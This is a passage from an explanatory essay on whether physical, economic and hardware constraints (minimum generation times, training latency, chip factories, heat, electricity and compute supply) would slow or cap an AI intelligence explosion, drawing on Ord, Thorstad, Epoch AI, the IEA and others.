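Each trip around a feedback loop takes time, which a smooth curve leaves out. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, the howl builds in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel that far. In AI development, a step can last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time.

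Suppose each round takes one year and adds A² to A, starting from A = 1. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year. In yearly rounds, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over the first five years, and passes 10 trillion in the sixth. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because each round adds a finite amount and only a finite number of rounds can happen by any date.

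Now suppose that each round adds only 1 to A, but the first round takes two years and every later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds fit into four years, so A passes every finite level within that time.

The generation time also has to shrink fast enough for A to become infinite in a finite time. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. The total time grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date.

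Ord's theorem covers all these cases. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. So any minimum generation time, whether a year or a microsecond, prevents growth from reaching infinity at a finite date, however much each generation gains.

Lengthening every round by the same percentage delays the point at which computers become infinitely fast, but adding a fixed amount of time to every round means they never reach it. If every round in the four-year series takes 50 percent longer, they reach it after six years. If every round takes one month longer, the first 20 doublings still take only 5.7 years.

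Some measures of capability can become infinite without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works between mistakes. If the system stops making mistakes on a given set of tasks, this time becomes infinite, but the system may still be unable to do anything else.

### A faster exponential, then a ceiling

Ord's list of possible ceilings includes gaps in training data, as well as limits on intelligence, resources and technology. The data may lack information nobody has put into words, so even a very intelligent system could not learn certain skills. The first AI in the series may also have weaknesses that stop improvement early. Growth might slow because there is little left to improve, or because the systems become too large and complicated to improve. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels.

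Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely to slow growth before any of these ceilings does. On the path he finds plausible, people do the research at first, and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and then levels off as capability nears a ceiling. This assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear instead.

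In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that AI systems improving their successors probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he didn't rule one out.

The four-year series shows how much a minimum generation time would matter:

| Shortest possible round | Gain when rounds stop getting shorter | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| no minimum | – | 4 years |
| 1 week | 128-fold | 4.2 years |
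| 1 month | 32-fold | 5.1 years |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 7.8 years |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 21 years |
| 2 years | 2-fold | 40 years |

If each round takes at least three months, the rounds stop getting shorter after a 16-fold gain. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, a further gain of more than 60,000-fold is still possible at that point, so the limit on speed would take effect long before the limit on level.

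### Training a new model

The minimum time for a round of improvement depends on what developers are improving. Ord's examples range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. The quick rounds probably can't sustain an intelligence explosion by themselves, because better tools and instructions can improve an unchanged model only so much.

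In early 2025, developers needed about three months to train a leading AI model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much training time would slow an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Leaving training time aside, its rough central estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Training must also become twice as fast, which a laboratory can achieve by using one more doubling to shorten the training run instead of making the model more capable. This raises the number of doublings from about five to six, but progress still accelerates.

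The delay is greater if AI suddenly takes over all the research while training is still slow. In one of Forethought's simulations, capability reached infinity after 5 months if developers could apply each improvement immediately. If they had to retrain, it took 16 months when the first training run lasted 100 days and 10 months when it lasted 30 days.

The estimate of six doublings assumes that laboratories can keep shortening their runs by splitting the work among more chips. This can only go so far, because some of the work has to happen in order. A model in training adjusts its parameters after each batch of text, and the next batch needs the adjusted parameters. Within a batch, the data has to pass through the model's layers one after another and then back again. Extra chips can share the work of one layer, but they can't start the next until they have that layer's results.

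Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how short a run can be. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. They assumed that each takes at least 9 microseconds, which covers starting the calculation and exchanging results between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* applies this to a model with 120 layers:

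4 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds per batch

At that rate, a model can train on about 1.8 billion batches in three months. If each batch has 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model needs 20 tokens for each parameter, it can have at most about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding more chips would not make a larger run possible in three months. Epoch AI calls this limit the "latency wall".

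Long before that, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, chips would start to spend so much time moving data that much of their computing power would be wasted. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training run was about 20 times smaller than this and about 20,000 times smaller than the latency wall. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year and last three months, they will reach the data-movement limit in about 2028 and the latency wall in about 2032 or 2033. Power and chip production were the biggest obstacles to larger runs up to 2030, according to The Decoder's summary of another Epoch AI study.

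The latency wall matters more to an intelligence explosion because it would require short training runs. Halving the length of a run halves the number of batches it can process. The model can then have only half as many parameters and learn from half as much text, so the largest possible run uses a quarter as much compute.

| Length of run | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 × 10³¹ |
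| 1 month | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 week | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 day | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 hour | 4 × 10²⁴ |

By this rule, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take at least 15 hours, or about 20 days if the laboratory used its chips efficiently. These times are very rough, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their limits on the size of a run could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. If better algorithms could produce an equally good model with a hundredth of the computation, the minimum time would fall to a tenth.

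Most of the 9 microseconds comes from the chips, their software and the network equipment, since light crosses a 100-metre hall in a third of a microsecond. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that a tenfold reduction in latency was perhaps the most that engineers could achieve without a major change in technology. That reduction would make the largest possible run a hundred times larger. But Epoch AI found that latency had improved less since 2017 than any other important measure of hardware performance.

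Developers could also use larger batches, so that a run needs fewer of them. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of how to adjust the parameters, but beyond a certain size the extra precision hardly helps. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how fast that size grows as models get larger. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most optimistic case, the latency wall for a three-month run moves to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which would take more energy than the world uses in a year. The wall is therefore mainly a practical constraint, and the fundamental limit set by the speed of light is much further away.

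### Building factories

Improvements to hardware take longer than improvements to software. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In remarks that SemiWiki reported in 2026, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company needs two to three years to build a factory and another one or two to bring it up to full production. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* gives the same construction time and adds that supply will probably remain tight for three years. TrendForce reported that TSMC had finished building its second factory in Arizona but would not start volume production there until the second half of 2027.

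If every round of improvement needed a new factory, that would be a serious obstacle to a rapid rise in machine intelligence. Each round would take three to five years, so only four to six would fit into 20 years. If each round doubled computing power, the total gain would be between 16-fold and 64-fold.

Many rounds don't need a new factory, however. Existing factories can make chips to a new design, and TSMC is converting some older production equipment to make more advanced chips. Companies can also build several factories at once, or start the next before the last is finished. This increases the supply of chips sooner, but it doesn't shorten the feedback loop, because lessons from running one factory come too late for those already built.

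When Wei said there were "no shortcuts", he was describing the industry as it is today. No known law of physics requires a factory to take three years to build. Robots working around the clock might build one much faster, though someone would have to build the robots first.

### Waiting for results

Some experiments take a fixed amount of time no matter how fast the experimenter thinks. A doctor who wants to know how patients are doing five years after a treatment has to wait five years. Max More made this objection in 1998.

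Running many trials at once can replace some of the waiting. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of 1,000 people in the same job who record their screens and wear cameras for four months. Together they would produce more than 300 years of experience for an AI to learn from. This works for skills that many people practise, but not for a process that lasts years. Learning is also slower for a job that only one person does, because the AI would have to follow that person like an apprentice.

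AI research is less exposed to such delays than medicine, because most of its experiments run on computers. But Forethought expects other problems with data to slow it down. Present models can use current techniques partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs that explain or apply them. When an AI invents a technique, no such material exists, so the next models may be worse at using it until an AI has produced enough examples. Forethought would be surprised if such problems made a software-driven intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

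Forethought also argues that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because they make every round harder by about the same proportion. This is correct for proportional delays, as in the four-year series that became a six-year one, but not for a wait of fixed length. If every round needed four months of new recordings, no round could take less than four months.

Forethought considers a shortage of computation a greater threat to an explosion than a shortage of data. Some new algorithms show their advantage only in very large training runs, so researchers may find fewer of them if their stock of chips stops growing. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly prevent a software-driven explosion. Researchers would then have to wait for more chips, so the slow pace of building factories would also slow software progress.

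### Fast progress with a minimum generation time

A minimum generation time would still allow progress that most people would find extremely fast. Ord notes that AI could be dangerous even if it made research ten times faster and never sped it up further, because each year would then bring a decade of progress. If each round took three months and doubled capability, capability would grow 16-fold a year. To convey what a research community 100 times its present size would mean, Solomonoff listed inventions and discoveries of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year.

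Even if each round of improvement took a year, 20 doublings could happen in about two decades, which is within Chalmers's timescale. Improvement would be too slow for that only if each round took several years or achieved much less than a doubling. Of the delays considered here, only building factories regularly takes that long, and it would limit the speed of improvement only if AI could not keep improving using chips from existing factories.

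## Will chips, heat and electricity slow progress first?

Factories are one of several obstacles that could hold AI back long before it reached a fundamental limit. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that there are enough of these obstacles to make an intelligence explosion implausible. Thorstad, a philosopher, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. But he doubts that their intelligence could grow fast for long enough to exceed human intelligence by as much as human intelligence exceeds that of mice. He doesn't claim that physics forbids an intelligence explosion.

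### Thorstad's argument and the replies

Thorstad thinks predictions of such growth need very strong evidence, because fast growth usually slows down. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to it that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

He also expects good ideas to become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by adding money and people, because their research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

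A single bottleneck can limit overall progress. If one-tenth of an algorithm's running time can't be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster, however much engineers speed up the rest. Better hardware also depends on mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could suddenly become thousands of times more efficient.

Progress also faces physical constraints. Dense circuits use a lot of energy and can overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms. Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

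Very few of these arguments rest on physics. Heat and the size of atoms are physical constraints, but the price of a factory and the falling productivity of research are economic ones. The bottleneck argument combines simple arithmetic with a guess about which tasks will be hard to automate. The comparison between transistors and intelligence depends on the choice of scale, as Ord's example of chess ratings showed.

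Thorstad also sets a demanding standard for an explosion. He points out that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he thinks exponential growth is often too slow to qualify. A thousandfold increase in twenty years would still be rapid by Chalmers's standard of decades. Thorstad could therefore be right about the hypothesis he attacks without ruling out the slower forecast.

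The main published reply is that AI could supply research effort faster than research gets harder. One reader made this point under *Summary*, a forum post that condenses the paper. By Thorstad's own figures for chips, Moore's law went through about 21 doublings while the research effort needed to sustain it rose eighteen-fold, or roughly 14 percent per doubling. If each doubling of software efficiency let a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, a 14 percent rise in difficulty would hardly slow progress.

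Improving AI software seems to get harder more quickly than improving chips did. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use estimates for three areas of AI research, whose central values imply that each doubling of efficiency makes the next one take about 44 to 78 percent more effort. That is still less than the 100 percent by which the AI workforce would grow. If nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

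These estimates are shaky, however. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent range includes values at which progress would slow. Chan and colleagues also note that the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra chips.

Another reader questioned whether the energy demands of computing had grown faster than computing itself. They have not, since chips use less energy per operation every year. But Thorstad cited the engineering literature on heat in reply, and he has a point about heat. Operations per chip grow faster than the energy per operation falls, so the whole chip gets hotter.

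### The end of Dennard scaling

Chips did not always get hotter as they improved. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

If a transistor's dimensions and voltage both shrink by 30 percent, its capacitance also falls by 30 percent and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 of its old value, or about half. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip can do nearly three times as much computation without giving off more heat. Manufacturers relied on this "Dennard scaling" for about three decades.

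Dennard scaling, the trend in which shrinking transistors kept a chip's power per unit area constant, ended in the mid-2000s because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor always leaks a little current when it is off. At room temperature, lowering the voltage at which it turns on by 60 millivolts makes it leak about ten times as much. The thermal motion of electrons sets this figure, so it is a fundamental limit for ordinary transistors. Supply voltages therefore got stuck near one volt. At a fixed voltage, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat.

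By 2004 a fast processor gave off about 100 watts of heat per square centimetre, more than ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate, so manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds as quickly. Intel's desktop processors had gone from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 38-fold increase. By 2024 they had reached 6.2 gigahertz.

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to build processors that work in parallel. Nvidia's H100 has nearly 17,000 simple arithmetic units, all running at less than 2 gigahertz. Parallel processors speed up only work that can be split into parts, for the same reason that Thorstad's algorithm could become only ten times faster. Neural networks suit them unusually well because most of their computation is matrix multiplication, which splits easily.

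The end of Dennard scaling is the best historical example of a physical limit stopping a trend in computing. Clock speeds almost stopped rising, but supercomputers continued to improve. IBM's Blue Gene/L performed 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in November 2005, and El Capitan reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025, about 6,400 times as many. Faster clocks account for only a small part of that gain.

### Transistors, heat and memory

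Moore's law still holds if one counts every transistor in a package. Thorstad's figures for 1972 and 2022 imply one doubling every two years. But designers now reach such totals partly by joining pieces of silicon. The H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece. Its successor, the B200, has 208 billion on two, only 30 percent more per piece. TSMC says its newest manufacturing process, in production since late 2025, fits about 15 percent more transistors into a given area than the one before. Many of the forecasters Thorstad cites expect Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others think it already has.

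Physical limits have hardly affected buyers of AI chips. Epoch AI found that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The gains came in spurts, as customers switched to each new generation of chips.

Thorstad says the best transistors are only ten times the diameter of an atom, but that is true of their thinnest parts at most. In the manufacturing process he cites, the centres of neighbouring transistors are about 50 nanometres apart, or roughly the width of 200 silicon atoms. Shrinking transistors further is difficult because electrons can tunnel through very thin barriers, a quantum effect that makes a transistor leak current even when it is off. This first became a problem in the insulating layer inside transistors, which by the early 2000s was about five atoms thick and leaked badly. In 2007 Intel switched to a hafnium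 compound that works as well in a thicker layer. Tunnelling will also set a minimum length for the transistor itself, probably around 5 nanometres for silicon. Manufacturers can then stack transistors on top of each other, but the inner layers are hard to cool.

Removing heat is already a problem for whole data centres. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that AI servers packed 11 times as much power into a given space in 2025 as in 2020, and it expects another fourfold increase by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Air can't carry away that much heat, so operators pipe liquid to the chips.

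Moving data is often a bigger problem than calculating with it. The engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from a separate memory chip took more than 100 times as much energy as multiplying it. Reading from memory can also limit a chip's speed. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second but read only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, so it has to perform about 300 operations on each byte it reads to run at full speed.

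An H100 running a language model with 70 billion parameters, stored as one byte each, has to read all 70 billion bytes to produce one token. The reading takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds, so with a single user the chip spends more than 99 percent of its time waiting for memory. Serving hundreds of users at once makes better use of the chip, because it can read the parameters once for all of them, but no single user gets an answer sooner. To make one copy of the model produce tokens faster, the operator has to spread it over more chips or buy faster memory.

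The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to AI chips, and expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

### Electricity and chip supply in 2026

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, 17 percent more than the year before. Those built for AI used 50 percent more. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts the world's total consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used about 1.7 percent of it. The agency expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3 percent of the world's total.

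That is an increase of 465 terawatt-hours over five years. The world's total electricity consumption will probably grow by more than twice as much in 2026 alone. The world has enough energy for AI, but developers need a lot of it in particular places at short notice, and grid connections are slow. Some American developers are building their own gas-fired plants, but orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, which has created a shortage. The IEA also calculates that a reliable plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses.

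Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The IEA concludes that bottlenecks have made the most aggressive forecasts for the next few years less likely, but says faster growth is possible after 2030.

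Chip production is still growing quickly, but less so than before. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s by January 2026.

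The largest data centre has grown faster than that. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis held the record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At the same pace, a site with the equivalent of 6 million would exist by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to be well ahead of Colossus 2 by then, but it should have only 3.7 million.

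The computation used in the largest training runs is growing fivefold a year, twice as fast as chip sales. Developers have managed this partly by training for longer. Epoch AI calculates that training time has increased about 1.4-fold a year and that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a limit that developers will probably reach around 2027. They have also used a growing share of the world's chips, but that share can't grow indefinitely either.

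By a rough calculation, 15 million H100s running for a year at 40 percent of their maximum speed perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, enough for 200 training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's. If training runs keep growing twice as fast as the supply of chips, in a little over four years one run will need a tenth of the supply. Developers also need chips for experiments and for their customers, so training runs will probably have to grow more slowly by about 2030. Epoch AI also expects that within a few years the leading laboratories' growth will depend more on total chip production.

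Money may run short at about the same time. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected them to invest 75 percent more in 2026. If that growth continued, they would invest a tenth of the world's economic output by the early 2030s.

### A cap or a delay?

None of these shortages limits how intelligent a machine can be, because a power station or memory factory that opens three years late only delays progress. One can estimate how much progress might slow from the IEA's forecast that AI data centres will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If chips also become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, total AI computing power will grow 16-fold in those five years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

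The next table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a millionfold at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast better software reduces the computation needed for a given result. A common estimate is threefold a year, and the lowest, for small models, is 1.5-fold a year.

| Growth in computing power per year | No software progress | Software improves 1.5-fold a year | Software improves threefold a year |
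|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (recent training runs) | 9 years | 7 years | 5 years |
| 2.5-fold (recent chip sales) | 15 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 1.7-fold (from the IEA's forecast) | 25 years | 14 years | 8 years |
| none | never | 34 years | 13 years |

If software keeps improving threefold a year, a sharp slowdown in hardware would delay progress by only a few years. Even with no new computing power, a millionfold gain would take 13 years, well within Chalmers's timescale. Thorstad's physical and economic constraints can therefore stretch progress from years to decades, but they would stop a rapid rise only if hardware stalled and caused software to stall too.

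### Can software progress without more chips?

The main disagreement about these constraints is whether software depends on hardware in this way. AI researchers use chips to test their ideas. OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI systems took over the research, they could produce ideas much more easily, but testing those ideas would still take a lot of computation. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought calls this "one of the strongest objections" to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

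Economists use the "elasticity of substitution" to measure how well one input can replace another. When it is zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. The table below uses a standard formula in which research depends equally on researchers and experiments, and keeps the number of chips for experiments fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times as many researchers | With 1 million times as many |
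|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 30-fold | 250,000-fold |

When the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is below 1, adding researchers alone can raise output only up to a limit, whereas above 1 output can keep growing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity with two models and got contradictory results. In the first, researchers and chips replace each other easily. For the second, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and the estimate was close to zero. They had too little data to tell which model is right.

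Chan and colleagues are unsure whether experiments have to get larger. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a very large model. But researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might learn to do this better.

The history of software progress seems at first to favour the pessimists. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length, found that software had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many of the best ideas apparently pay off only with a lot of computation. In an extreme version of this, a model's capability is

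capability = (the smaller of software quality and computation) × computation

If software quality and computation are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising software quality to a million changes nothing until developers get more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation for this finding. Developers expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that would work well at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. The data can't show whether such methods exist, because leading developers have never had to look for them.

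AI does not yet seem to improve itself fast enough to sustain an acceleration with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that sustaining one would require research productivity to rise by about 15 percent for each point that a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The company's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point. To reach 15 percent, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive.

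Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the benefit per point has been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

A test by the research organization METR suggests that ideas may run out before chips do. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of computation, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each percent. This is a small-scale example of Thorstad's fishing pond, though more capable agents might find what these ones missed.

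An AI workforce could run on existing chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's current chips can produce about 10¹³ tokens a day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens to do what a human researcher does in a day, so these chips could do the work of 20 million researchers if the models were good enough, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI would have to take many of those chips away from its customers, and a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time.

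Better software could probably make up for a few years of slow hardware growth, but there is little evidence that it could sustain an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips. Developers are unlikely to be limited to a fixed number soon. Even at the slow pace that the IEA's forecast implies, computing power would double about every 15 months, and AI researchers would have more chips for experiments each year.

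## What evidence would show that a limit is near?

If AI progress slowed next year, the cause could be a shortage of chips, a run of bad ideas or a law of physics. A graph of the slowdown might look the same in all three cases. Other evidence can distinguish these causes, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

### Theorems, shared ceilings and single slowdowns

The strongest evidence would be a theorem or law of physics that applies to every possible design and sets a limit close to present levels. People often overestimate what such a result covers, as von Neumann did with the minimum heat that logic operations release. The theorems that AI systems proved in November 2026 concern particular tasks, so none of them limits intelligence in general.

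Without a theorem, the best evidence that a limit is near would be very different designs that all stopped improving at the same level. The speed of light is an example of such a limit. In 1964 the physicist William Bertozzi published an experiment in which he gave electrons more and more energy and timed them over a fixed distance. With half a million electronvolts, they travelled at about 87 percent of the speed of light. With 30 times as much energy, they should have reached nearly eight times the speed of light according to Newton's laws, but Bertozzi measured a speed he couldn't distinguish from that of light. Protons have the same maximum speed, so the limit can't be a peculiarity of electrons or of one machine.

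Today's leading AI systems are too similar for a good test of this kind. Nearly all are neural networks that learned from much the same text and run on similar chips. If they all stalled together, gaps in the text could explain it. A stall would be much stronger evidence of a limit if it also affected systems that learn from their own experiments or run on a different kind of hardware.

Falling returns are weaker evidence of a limit, even when computation, data and research are all increasing. They are normal in a technology that is still improving, as the history of Moore's law shows. They point to a limit only if progress slows almost to a stop while every input keeps growing. Every input has to grow because a laboratory with ten times the computation but no new data may just be short of data.

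A slowdown in one technology is the weakest evidence that a limit is near. In 1993, Vinge described a levelling off in hardware as a symptom of such a limit. Clock speeds did level off, but supercomputers kept improving.

### Why growth curves mislead

Nothing physical can grow exponentially forever, but knowing this doesn't help much in predicting when growth will slow. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Aaronson credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with knowing that every apparent exponential is really an S-curve or some other curve, but disagreed with him about how long the trends would last. Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises. Eighteen years later, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that the best specialists had failed to solve.

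The simplest S-curve, which Ord uses as a model of saturation, comes from adding one term to the equation for exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is capability and K is the ceiling. The second term is negligible while A is far below K and cancels the first when A reaches K. In the next table, all three quantities start at 1 and at first double once per period.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1 million |
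|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 999 | 512,000 |

For the first six periods, a measurement that could be wrong by 10 percent would not distinguish the S-curve from the exponential. An S-curve of this kind falls below an exponential by a percentage about equal to the share of its ceiling it has already reached. When it is 10 percent behind, it is at about a tenth of its ceiling and has little more than three doublings left.

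Some limits would slow growth earlier, giving more warning. In a Gompertz curve, which biologists use to describe the growth of tumours, growth slows a little with every doubling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the growth rate has already halved after a thousandfold gain, with another thousandfold gain to come. A long run of steady growth therefore rules out nearby limits of this kind but not those that give less warning, and nobody knows which kind AI would face.

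Growth curves are as unreliable for predicting an explosion as they are for predicting a limit. A rising growth rate doesn't mean that capability will reach infinity at some date. If capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the third and so on, after t months it would be roughly e^(0.05t²) times its starting level, which is always finite. Ord concludes that returns over a finite period can't settle whether an explosion will happen, because that depends on the whole curve, including the part not yet observed. He still counts rising returns as some evidence for an explosion and falling returns as some evidence against one.

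A trend can also speed up or slow down because the mix of things it measures changes. According to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew.

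In a hypothetical example, one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays constant.

### The record of predicted chip limits

People have often predicted that progress in chipmaking was about to end. Hiroshi Iwai, who worked on several generations of transistors as an engineer at Toshiba, has collected some of these predictions in his lectures. The dates in the last column are approximate, and in the later rows they refer to the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current.

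| When experts made the prediction | Smallest feature they expected | Reason | When chips passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 1 micrometre | Very short transistors would not switch off properly | 1990 |
| Early 1980s | 0.5 micrometres | Electrical resistance at the transistor's ends | 1995 |
| Early 1980s | 0.25 micrometres | Electrons tunnelling through the insulating layer | 1999 |
| Late 1980s | 0.1 micrometres | Several obstacles at once | 2003 |
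| 2000 | 50 nanometres | Several obstacles at once | 2006 |
| 2000 | 10 nanometres | Possibly fundamental | Not yet |

Most of these experts were right about the physics. Electrons did tunnel through the insulating layer, and manufacturers eventually had to change its material. But the experts wrongly assumed that the rest of the design would stay the same.

Optical lithography has a similar history. The finest closely spaced lines that a machine can print have a width of about

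line width = k × wavelength ÷ aperture

The aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k depends on the rest of the process. A leading machine of 1978 used light of 436 nanometres with an aperture of 0.28 and a k of about 0.8, which gives lines about 1.25 micrometres wide. Many engineers expected x-rays or electron beams to replace light once lines reached about 1 micrometre. IBM installed a particle accelerator at a chip plant in New York State to produce x-rays, but the industry never adopted the method for mass production.

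By about 2010, chipmakers were printing lines 40 nanometres wide with ordinary optics. They had reduced the wavelength to 193 nanometres and k to about 0.28, and had raised the aperture to 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the chip. Together, these changes made the lines about 31 times narrower.

Only part of the formula is a law of physics. In a single exposure, k can't fall below 0.25 for closely spaced lines. Chipmakers got finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times with the lines shifted, and later by switching to extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The companies developing this technology had hoped to use it by about 2005, but it entered mass production only around 2019.

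The record is a good reason to distrust claims that a practical constraint is final, but not to expect exceptions to the laws of physics. The floor on k still holds, and the rule about leakage that ended Dennard scaling still keeps voltages up. The 10-nanometre prediction may also prove right, since gates in the most advanced chips are still slightly longer than that.

Chipmaking is also an unusually favourable example. Customers paid for decades of research because each generation of chips was worth more to them than the last. Airliners, by contrast, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. A faster airliner is physically possible, but drag rises steeply near the speed of sound and few passengers would pay for the extra fuel. A practical constraint can therefore last half a century if removing it isn't worth the money.

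### Epoch AI's index

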